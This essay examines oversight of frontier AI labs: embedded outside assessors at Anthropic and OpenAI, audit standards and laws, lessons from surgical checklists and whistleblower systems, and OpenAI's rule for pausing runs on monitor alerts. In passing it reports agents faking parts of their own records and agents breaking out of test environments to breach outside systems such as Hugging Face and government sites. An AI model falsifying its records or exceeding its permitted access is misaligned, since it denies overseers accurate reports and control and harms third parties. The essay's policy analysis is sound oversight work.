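Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October the company announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, office space, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to a report on a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

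In its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's recent work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern and arguably a good one for safety. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But as assessors see more confidential information, readers increasingly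 have to trust the assessor's judgement instead of the company's.

Some of METR's assessments are less thorough. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from the company, including benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. A press release could truthfully describe both this assessment and the work of the six embedded staff as "independent evaluation by METR".

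### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, soon after Amodei's promise, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would send in staff:

- **Apollo Research** has the longest published term. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, and whether anyone could detect this from their reasoning.
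- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including any that the company's own tests missed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work.

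NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said this fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

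The last of these rules would have mattered in the summer. Under Apollo's terms, the two employees who emailed executives about unmonitored tests could not have explained their concern to the assessors in confidence unless OpenAI had approved them in advance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. (If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.)

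The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models has a similar problem. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so Transluce could find the same behaviour in a similar model and be unable to tell the public. It would still give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Some of the limits on publication are also reasonable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that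 OpenAI wants labs to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice in computer security because attackers can exploit an unfixed flaw.

None of this amounts to employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a retreat, but he welcomes OpenAI's voluntary decision to bring in credible critics. Both judgments seem right. The programme could still grow into what Altman promised, and OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

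The most useful term of Transluce's agreement with OpenAI may be the right to publish what access Transluce requested and what OpenAI granted or refused. Those disclosures should show within a few months how open OpenAI was to requests. These assessments have no results to judge yet, since Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December.

### How the labs' assessors compare with other inspectors

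Outside assessments of AI labs include almost no surprise checks. Assessors arrive on agreed dates, and OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team beforehand. This matters less than it would in a hospital, because assessors mostly study past records, and a lab can't change how it has already behaved. Who chooses the records matters more, as the jump from 285 transcripts to 1,196 showed. But records are less useful for finding out whether on-call staff would stop a dangerous test, which requires staging an alert without warning. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by working with METR on an exercise to stress-test its monitors, though the exercise tests whether the software detects a problem more than whether people act on it.

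Outside assessors of AI labs are more financially independent than most private auditors, since an assessor that takes no fee can't lose one by being honest. But it can still lose access, which an organization that specializes in studying labs from the inside badly needs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to step aside.

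Gyges is right that METR would struggle to meet an accountant's standard of independence, but goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October, and its access grew over the same months, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't just looking for a friendly reviewer for show. The harder test would come if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to release, and nobody knows whether it would then keep its access.

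Assessing several labs together can make retaliation harder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none had the right to approve the industry-wide report. Even so, METR said it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

These assessors' greatest strength is their expertise. They know the models well enough to build their own tests and spot gaps in a company's data. But there are few of them, and the labs are keen to hire people with the same skills. METR now has commitments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that a lab might buy is in an awkward position, even if it refuses the offer. OpenAI's protocols do include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

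Outside assessment of AI labs is weakest on enforcement. METR can say that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold, but it can't require Anthropic to act as though it had. The only penalty is publicity, which has some effect. According to NPR, METR's report on how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research alarmed others in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. But publicity is a much weaker penalty than those behind Gujarat's audits or INPO's grades.

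The labs' use of critical outsiders is already more than symbolic for studying models, but much closer to symbolic for examining how the companies are run. Assessors have published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to the companies, and preparing for the assessments exposed an incident that Anthropic had missed. None of these assessments was designed to find out whether managers listen to warnings, whether release dates override safety advice, or why people who see a problem don't stop the work. To answer such questions, an assessor needs freer access to staff and their messages, which OpenAI has so far withheld. Anthropic's arrangement with METR may be broad enough, but METR's published work there has been about risk from the models.

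### Making audits comparable and compulsory

A lab can be called "independently assessed" after almost any kind of review, so *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors state how much confidence their work should give, using a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels, they see more confidential information, examine more of the company, and rely less on what it tells them. The highest level calls for continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

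On this scale, METR's October review and the six days at OpenAI both seem to belong near the bottom, because the assessors depended on material the company supplied. METR's embedded team at Anthropic might rank higher. A common scale would make these differences clear to people who don't read the details of each assessment. But the level reflects how sure the auditor is of the answer and doesn't measure whether the question was worth asking.

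Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making audits a legal duty. Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company will no longer be able to end its audits because it dislikes the findings, which partly answers Gyges's complaint about authority. But a yearly audit is slow for an industry in which one company, OpenAI, made three major releases between May and September 2026.

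The audit requirement could also make auditors less independent than the assessors the labs use now. Nonprofits that refuse fees may lack the staff or the desire to audit every large developer each year. Commercial firms will gladly do it, but if each lab chooses and pays its own auditor, the firms will have the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had. Illinois could avoid this by copying Gujarat's reforms.

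Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Accord's six signatories, plan to set up their own standards body. AI auditors badly need agreed standards, and the labs know more than anyone else about what would be workable, but they also have an interest in standards they already meet.

Self-regulation by American auditors failed before Enron. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a better record, and it has every nuclear utility as a member and the backing of a federal regulator. A standards body for AI is more likely to resemble INPO if Meta and xAI also have to meet its standards and someone outside the industry can penalize labs that don't.

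## Checklists and procedures at the point of work

Auditors and standards bodies can require a procedure, but whether it helps depends on how the staff on shift use it. Surgery is useful for studying this because thousands of hospitals have adopted nearly the same checklist. Deaths fell by almost half in the best-known study of the checklist but barely changed in a much larger one.

### The surgical checklist

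The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation.

| Pause | What the team confirms | What this can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | The patient's identity, consent and operation, the mark on the body, allergies, a working oxygen monitor, and plans for breathing trouble or heavy bleeding | The wrong patient or the wrong side, a dangerous drug, no fluids ready |
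| Time out, before the first cut | Everyone's name and role, the patient and procedure again, what might go wrong, antibiotics within the past hour, and scans on display | Infection, unexpected bleeding, a worry that only one person has |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | The procedure performed, counts of needles, sponges and instruments, labels on specimens, faulty equipment, and concerns about recovery | A sponge left inside the patient, a mislabelled biopsy, gaps in aftercare |

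One person could check many of these items silently, but the introductions and the review of what might go wrong require a conversation. These two steps may also matter most, because they give a nurse or anaesthetist a chance to raise a worry while there is still time to act on it.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, by comparing patients before and after each hospital adopted it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison for 101 hospitals, nearly all those in the province that perform surgery. Ontario's health ministry had ordered public reporting of how often each hospital used a checklist.

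| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Urbach and colleagues reported no significant reduction in deaths or complications in Ontario. The checklist may still have had some effect, since their estimate is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the checklist caused the small drop in deaths they observed, it saved about 60 lives in three months. But their data are hard to reconcile with a halving of deaths, and complications hardly changed.

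### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study had a comparison group. In the first, staff also knew that researchers were measuring their results. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference, but staff could have been trying harder throughout the study. The advantages of the study by Urbach and colleagues are its size and its coverage of almost every hospital in the province, including those with disappointing results.

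Patients in Ontario also had less to gain from the checklist. About 61% of the procedures did not require a hospital stay, and a fifth were eye operations, in which deaths are very rare. This low risk limited how many deaths per thousand operations the checklist could prevent, but it doesn't explain why the proportional fall was so small. Even among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a proportional fall of about 8%.

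In a later debate, *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019), Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande objected that the Ontario researchers had measured results too soon, only three months after hospitals adopted the checklist. The objection also applies to Haynes and Gawande’s own study, which began collecting results in the first week of use. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

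Their better argument is that many hospitals in Ontario ticked the boxes on the checklist without having the conversations it calls for. Ontario did not require team training, and more than a third of the hospitals started using a checklist in the same month, April 2010, shortly before public reporting began. From July 2010, hospitals across the province reported using it in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, who doubted such figures. But hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that waited, which counts against this explanation.

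The results from individual hospitals in the first study suggest that the checklist can work in more than one way. At one hospital, it changed what staff did. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Another hospital was already taking all six measured safety steps for 94% of its patients, and that share did not change, yet its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better conversation within teams might explain this drop, though the researchers couldn't measure how well teams carried out their briefings. Luck, or the extra attention that comes with being in a study, might also explain it.

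I think the main explanations are that the first study probably overstated the benefit and that many Ontario teams probably used the checklist superficially.

A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, found mixed results too.

### What the record shows and what the camera shows

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Copenhagen researchers Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The records listed 89% of the checklist items as completed, but the video showed that teams had completed 47%.

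| Item | Done, according to the record | Done, on video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |
| Anaesthesia staff review what might go wrong | 89% | 22% |
| Surgeon reviews what might go wrong | 91% | 69% |
| Team confirms the patient's identity before the first cut | 100% | 100% |

The gap exaggerates how many checks staff skipped, because the researchers credited an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff counted the sponges and instruments in every operation, for example, but often too early to get credit. The study also covers only one operating room. Still, saying things aloud is the purpose of the checklist, and staff almost never introduced themselves. The typical time out lasted about 40 seconds. One nurse ticked all the boxes on a computer screen, so a completed form didn't show that the team had done the checks.

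In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) reported similar problems at a children's hospital. Staff often missed individual items, and Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. If Ontario's hospitals were like the one in Copenhagen, their near-perfect compliance figures are very weak evidence of how teams behaved.

### Training the team

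American veterans' hospitals put much more effort into teaching surgical teams to talk to each other. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) describe the program in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to use checklists to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Trainers then coached each hospital by telephone for a year.

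Deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had the training and by 7% in 34 that had not yet had it. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and hospitals with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Both groups finished at 14. Among hospitals with similar starting rates, however, the decline was still about 50% greater with training. Deaths also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme. In *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, which followed up this work, Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found improvements in complications as well.

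This is fairly good evidence for the whole package, but it can't separate the effect of the training from that of the checklists. Results from South Carolina have the same limitation. Haynes and Gawande point out that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not in other hospitals in the state. Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick reply that hospitals able to finish such a programme would probably have improved anyway. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this, but argue that even motivated teams need a tool.

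The only randomized trial Urbach and Dimick could cite took place in two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. It also excluded patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist, which probably exaggerated the checklist's benefit.

### Michigan and the attempt to match it

A second example comes from intensive care, where doctors often put a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein, into very sick patients. Bacteria can enter the blood along the line and cause an infection. In 2004, intensive-care units in Michigan began a programme, led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University, to prevent these infections. Its checklist had five steps: wash your hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes and wear full protective clothing, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines that the patient no longer needs.

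Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 within 18 months. ESCP EAGLE's *Checklist principles*, training material for bowel surgeons, treats the result as proof that checklists can improve safety, but each unit in the programme also had a doctor and a nurse leading the work, a cart with all the necessary supplies, and regular reports of its own infection rate. Except in emergencies, staff were to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

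In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), the sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues tried to explain the programme's success. They argued that units joined partly because their peers had, and that the programme then built a community whose members compared results and felt answerable to one another. It also persuaded staff that these infections were a solvable problem rather than an unavoidable part of intensive care. Pronovost co-wrote the paper, so it is partly an insider's account, and it was written after the results were known.

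From 2009, England tried to repeat the programme under the name Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days of line use, but the decline did not speed up after hospitals received their training. Researchers could check this because groups of hospitals joined at different times. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care fell over the same period, which suggests that something broader was driving the improvement.

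When Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied the English units first-hand, they found that many staff saw the programme as one more government initiative and thought they were already doing what it asked. Some may have been, since England had run several infection campaigns and started with a much lower infection rate than Michigan. The units also differed in how they looked for infections and counted them, so a low figure could mean clean practice or less testing.

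The English result raises some doubt about the Michigan result too. The original Michigan study had no comparison group, so part of the fall it reported could reflect a general decline. Even so, Michigan went further than a written rule usually does, by giving nurses both a reason and permission to stop a doctor.

### How procedures pile up

A hospital or lab that learns from each accident may still end up with too many procedures. In 2018, the safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, summarize the three ways in which Rae and colleagues think it builds up:

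- **Duplication:** two forms do the same job.
- **Generalization:** a rule for dangerous work spreads to people who don't do any, such as office staff.
- **Over-specification:** a simple precaution grows into a long set of detailed instructions.

Clutter lasts because adding a procedure is much easier than removing one. Accidents create pressure to add procedures, but nothing comparable prompts managers to remove them. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, from myosh, a company that sells safety software, reports research in which none of the organizations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* notes that construction companies are reluctant to remove procedures even though people in the industry worry about bloated systems. Their reluctance is understandable, because a manager who drops a useless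 form gets little credit but will have to explain the decision if someone is later hurt.

Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with safety practitioners and observed work on 11 construction sites. They distinguish activities that are worthless in themselves from useful ones that become clutter because of how people design or use them. The surgical checklist can clearly become clutter in the second way. In Copenhagen, the solution would be to fix how teams use it, perhaps by cutting items that nobody needs to say aloud, rather than to abolish it.

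The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that clutter causes serious injuries. The main arguments against it are that it takes time and makes people cynical. So a lab shouldn't assume that either cutting or adding procedures will make it safer.

### Testing a rule to stop the run

The following conclusions about AI labs are inferences from hospitals and construction sites. OpenAI announced a rule that responders should pause a run unless they can rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, but it gave no figures on drills, false alarms or stopped runs.

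The rule resembles the Michigan nurses' power to stop a doctor, and it could fail in the way the Copenhagen checklist did. A responder who marks an alert as a false positive has formally complied, even if nobody investigated it properly. Suppose a monitor issues 100 severe alerts and 95 are false. A team that dismisses every alert within five minutes will be right 95% of the time and meet every deadline, but it will let all five real incidents continue.

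The design also has two weak points. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause the run, which is a long time for agents that work this fast. Three teams also receive the alert together, and each might expect another to act. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Until then, it would help to name one person on each shift who must make the decision.

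Four kinds of record would help show whether staff are using the rule as intended:

- **Drills.** The lab should stage severe alerts without warning, including some on important runs close to a release, and record how long it takes someone to stop the run. OpenAI's 2025 decision to give safety drills a lower priority makes this record especially relevant.
- **False alarms.** The lab should record how many severe alerts responders dismiss, how long they spend on each and what evidence they rely on. Someone outside the team should then reinvestigate a random sample, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. In the example above, a sample of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the five real incidents.
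- **Runs stopped.** The log should show who stopped each run, who allowed it to restart and why. It should include some stops that turned out to be unnecessary. If every stopped run was truly dangerous, responders are probably waiting for proof, which is what the rule is supposed to prevent.
- **No penalty for stopping.** The most informative cases are those in which someone stopped an expensive run by mistake. An assessor could ask what the person's manager said, whether the person's pay or promotion suffered, and whether that person is still on the on-call rota.

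No single record is enough to show whether a monitor works. A low false-alarm rate, for example, might mean that the monitor is accurate or that the lab has set it to ignore anything doubtful. Drills can help distinguish between the two if they begin with suspicious behaviour that the monitor has to detect, rather than with an alert that someone sends by hand.

The rule could also fail if the top tier accumulates too many kinds of alert. Managers will be tempted to add another after each incident, until responders get so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously. Before adding a new kind, the lab could run it on the previous month's activity and count how many extra pages it would have sent.

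## Incident reports and protection for staff who object

OpenAI's 30-minute rule starts with an alert from a monitor, but many dangers come to light when an engineer notices something odd and tells somebody. Reporting channels and bans on retaliation are meant to make staff more likely to speak up. American companies whose staff reported more have tended to face fewer fines and lawsuits, but the law protecting people who report worked badly in its early years.

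### Where a concern gets lost

A concern makes people safer only if someone recognizes a danger and speaks up, the message reaches someone with the power to act, and that person acts. Before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team's observations never reached the leaders who needed them, while two employees' emails reached top executives but, by their account, changed nothing.

Suppose each of the first three steps succeeds 80% of the time, but managers act on only 20% of the concerns that reach them. About 10% of dangers then lead to action. A hotline that got everyone to speak up would raise this to only 13%. If managers instead acted on 80% of concerns, it would rise to 41%. The steps also affect each other, since staff who see concerns ignored may not report again.

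Hotlines mainly help employees speak up. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, list reasons why an employee might avoid going to a supervisor. The supervisor may be part of the problem, or the employee may fear retaliation or not want to be associated with the fallout. An anonymous channel can avoid all of these problems and carry a message past middle managers, but it can't make senior leaders want to hear it.

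### Why report counts mislead

Suppose a company has 100 hazards in a year and staff report 10 of them. The next year it has 80 hazards and staff report 40 of them. Reports have quadrupled even though the company has become safer. The number of unreported hazards has also fallen, from 90 to 40.

It is more worrying when hazards rise but reports fall. If hazards rise to 150 and frightened staff report only 4% of them, the company gets six reports and appears to have had its safest year.

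Real report counts are just as ambiguous. In *Throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) ask whether sexual harassment claims surged in 2017, as the #MeToo movement grew, because harassment increased or because people were more willing to talk about it. Some executives nevertheless aim for zero reports, according to NAVEX's *Research whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*. They can easily reach that goal by not telling staff that the reporting hotline exists.

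A company needs a separate estimate of how many problems there were to interpret a count of reports. AI labs can get one unusually easily because they keep transcripts of what their agents do. If a search of the transcripts turned up 50 serious incidents and staff had reported 10 of them, the reporting rate would be about 20%, and the lab could see whether it improved. This would work only for misbehavior by models, since transcripts don't record a manager who ignored a warning. Even then, the transcripts may not be reliable, because METR and Redwood found that some agents at OpenAI had faked part of the record.

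### Companies that use their hotlines more

Stubben and Welch had access to nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 public companies, all customers of the hotline provider NAVEX Global. They found that companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and that the amounts involved were smaller.

*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same researchers, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A company that used its hotline one standard deviation more than another had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Companies that used their hotlines more did not have more complaints to regulators, so there was no sign that hotlines encouraged staff to complain outside the company.

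Companies with more hotline reports faced fewer lawsuits. This is good evidence against treating a high count as a bad sign, because if more reports simply meant more wrongdoing, those companies should have been sued more. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent harm. Companies that used their hotlines heavily were also more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used them less, so good management may explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. A hotline could also reduce lawsuits by giving managers time to settle complaints quietly.

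About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, which was the reason Congress had required hotlines. An AI lab's hotline could likewise receive many reports but none about dangers from its models.

The count also gives little information about what happens after someone calls. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), a field study of hotlines, points out that little was known, beyond isolated examples, about how hotlines respond to real allegations. A lab's auditor could find out by submitting a realistic concern and seeing who replies.

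### How aviation protects people who report

In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots and has no airline to protect, has run the programme since 1976.

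A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, giving a name and contact details so that analysts can ask questions. NASA then removes the identifying details from the report, returns the slip with the pilot's name on it, and warns people who can fix the problem. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was accidental and the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another recent violation.

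This design gives people a reason to report, because filing a report can protect them from penalties. It also spreads warnings between competing airlines, and such a warning might have saved the TWA flight. But nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

AI labs could use a similar shared reporting system. Several of them had agents break out of test environments in 2026, and the others might have learned of the problem earlier through such a system. Copying the protection for people who report would be harder, because the FAA's promise restrains the regulator, while an AI researcher has more to fear from an employer. Removing names from reports also protects people better among many thousands of pilots than at a lab where perhaps ten people know about an unreleased model.

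### How Sarbanes-Oxley's protections worked in practice

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to protect employees from their employers. It required the audit committee of every listed company to set up a channel for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from staff. Most seem to have done so, though Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that have reported a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness since 2008.

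The Act also banned retaliation against employees who reported suspected fraud. A company could not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass" or otherwise discriminate against them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. An employee had to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. An employee who won could get the job back, with lost pay. One scholar called the provision the "gold standard" of whistleblower protection.

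Very few of the first claimants won. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision from roughly the first three years. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, investigated the complaints first. It resolved 361 cases and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges then reviewed 93 of the agency's decisions and found for six employees.

Most of the others lost before anyone had decided whether the company had retaliated:

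- **The deadline.** Employees had only 90 days to complain. Missing it accounted for 18% of the losses at OSHA and a third of those before judges.
- **The employer.** Judges consistently held that the Act did not cover private subsidiaries and contractors of public companies.
- **The subject.** Someone who reported fraud in general, rather than fraud on shareholders, could lose protection.

Employees won 10.7% of the cases in which OSHA considered whether a report had led to the punishment. They won 55.6% of the cases in which judges considered that question, but there were very few of these. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying a test that Congress had written to favour employees.

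A low success rate does not prove that the law failed. Many complaints may have been weak, and companies may have settled the strongest ones before anybody filed. A ban can also deter retaliation without producing any winning cases. But weak complaints probably weren't the main reason for the losses, since Moberly's account shows that most claimants never got a decision on the facts. The success rate also stayed low. By June 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066 (Center for Public Integrity, 2010).

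The law has since become more favourable to employees. Congress doubled the deadline to 180 days in 2010 and extended the Act to subsidiaries. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee need not prove "retaliatory intent" (SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). Moberly's figures are therefore a poor guide to a claimant's chances today, but they are more useful for judging what may happen when a new law protects people who report and officials have yet to decide whom it covers.

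### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI researchers had a more basic problem than any of these claimants, because the dangers they worried about often broke no law.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), and made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*.

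After press coverage in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. This was a real change, but publicity brought it about, and confidentiality agreements stayed in place.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which cover illegal conduct, did not help. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

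### What state law protects and requires

California's SB 53 partly addresses the concerns in the letter. As Kodama and Chen explain, it protects California employees whose job is to assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no one has broken a law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The updates are useful because employees learn whether anyone acted on their concerns.

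Staff who have no responsibility for risk, such as an engineer who only trains models, are protected only when they report a suspected violation of law. Breaking a published safety framework counts as a violation, so the engineer could safely report that. But a vaguely worded framework is harder to break, so it leaves staff with less protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who was eligible for protection.

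The company itself must report some incidents to the authorities, and the deadlines vary widely.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
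| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU Code also requires an analysis of the root cause, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's deadline runs from the day the company discovers the incident. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4 and a 72-hour deadline on July 23. The agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems since at least July 11. A shorter deadline would not have shortened those nine days, and a company that looks less carefully for incidents gets more time to report them.

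SB 53 may not have required a report. Its main categories involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, so they don't cover a break-in that hurts nobody. The law also covers models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls, which might include agents that faked their records, but a lawyer could argue either way. The EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better.

### Late disclosures in 2026

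*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) lists three that involved OpenAI's agents, at a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government agencies. Koch and his co-authors, advocates who help AI whistleblowers, write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others. Altman conceded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

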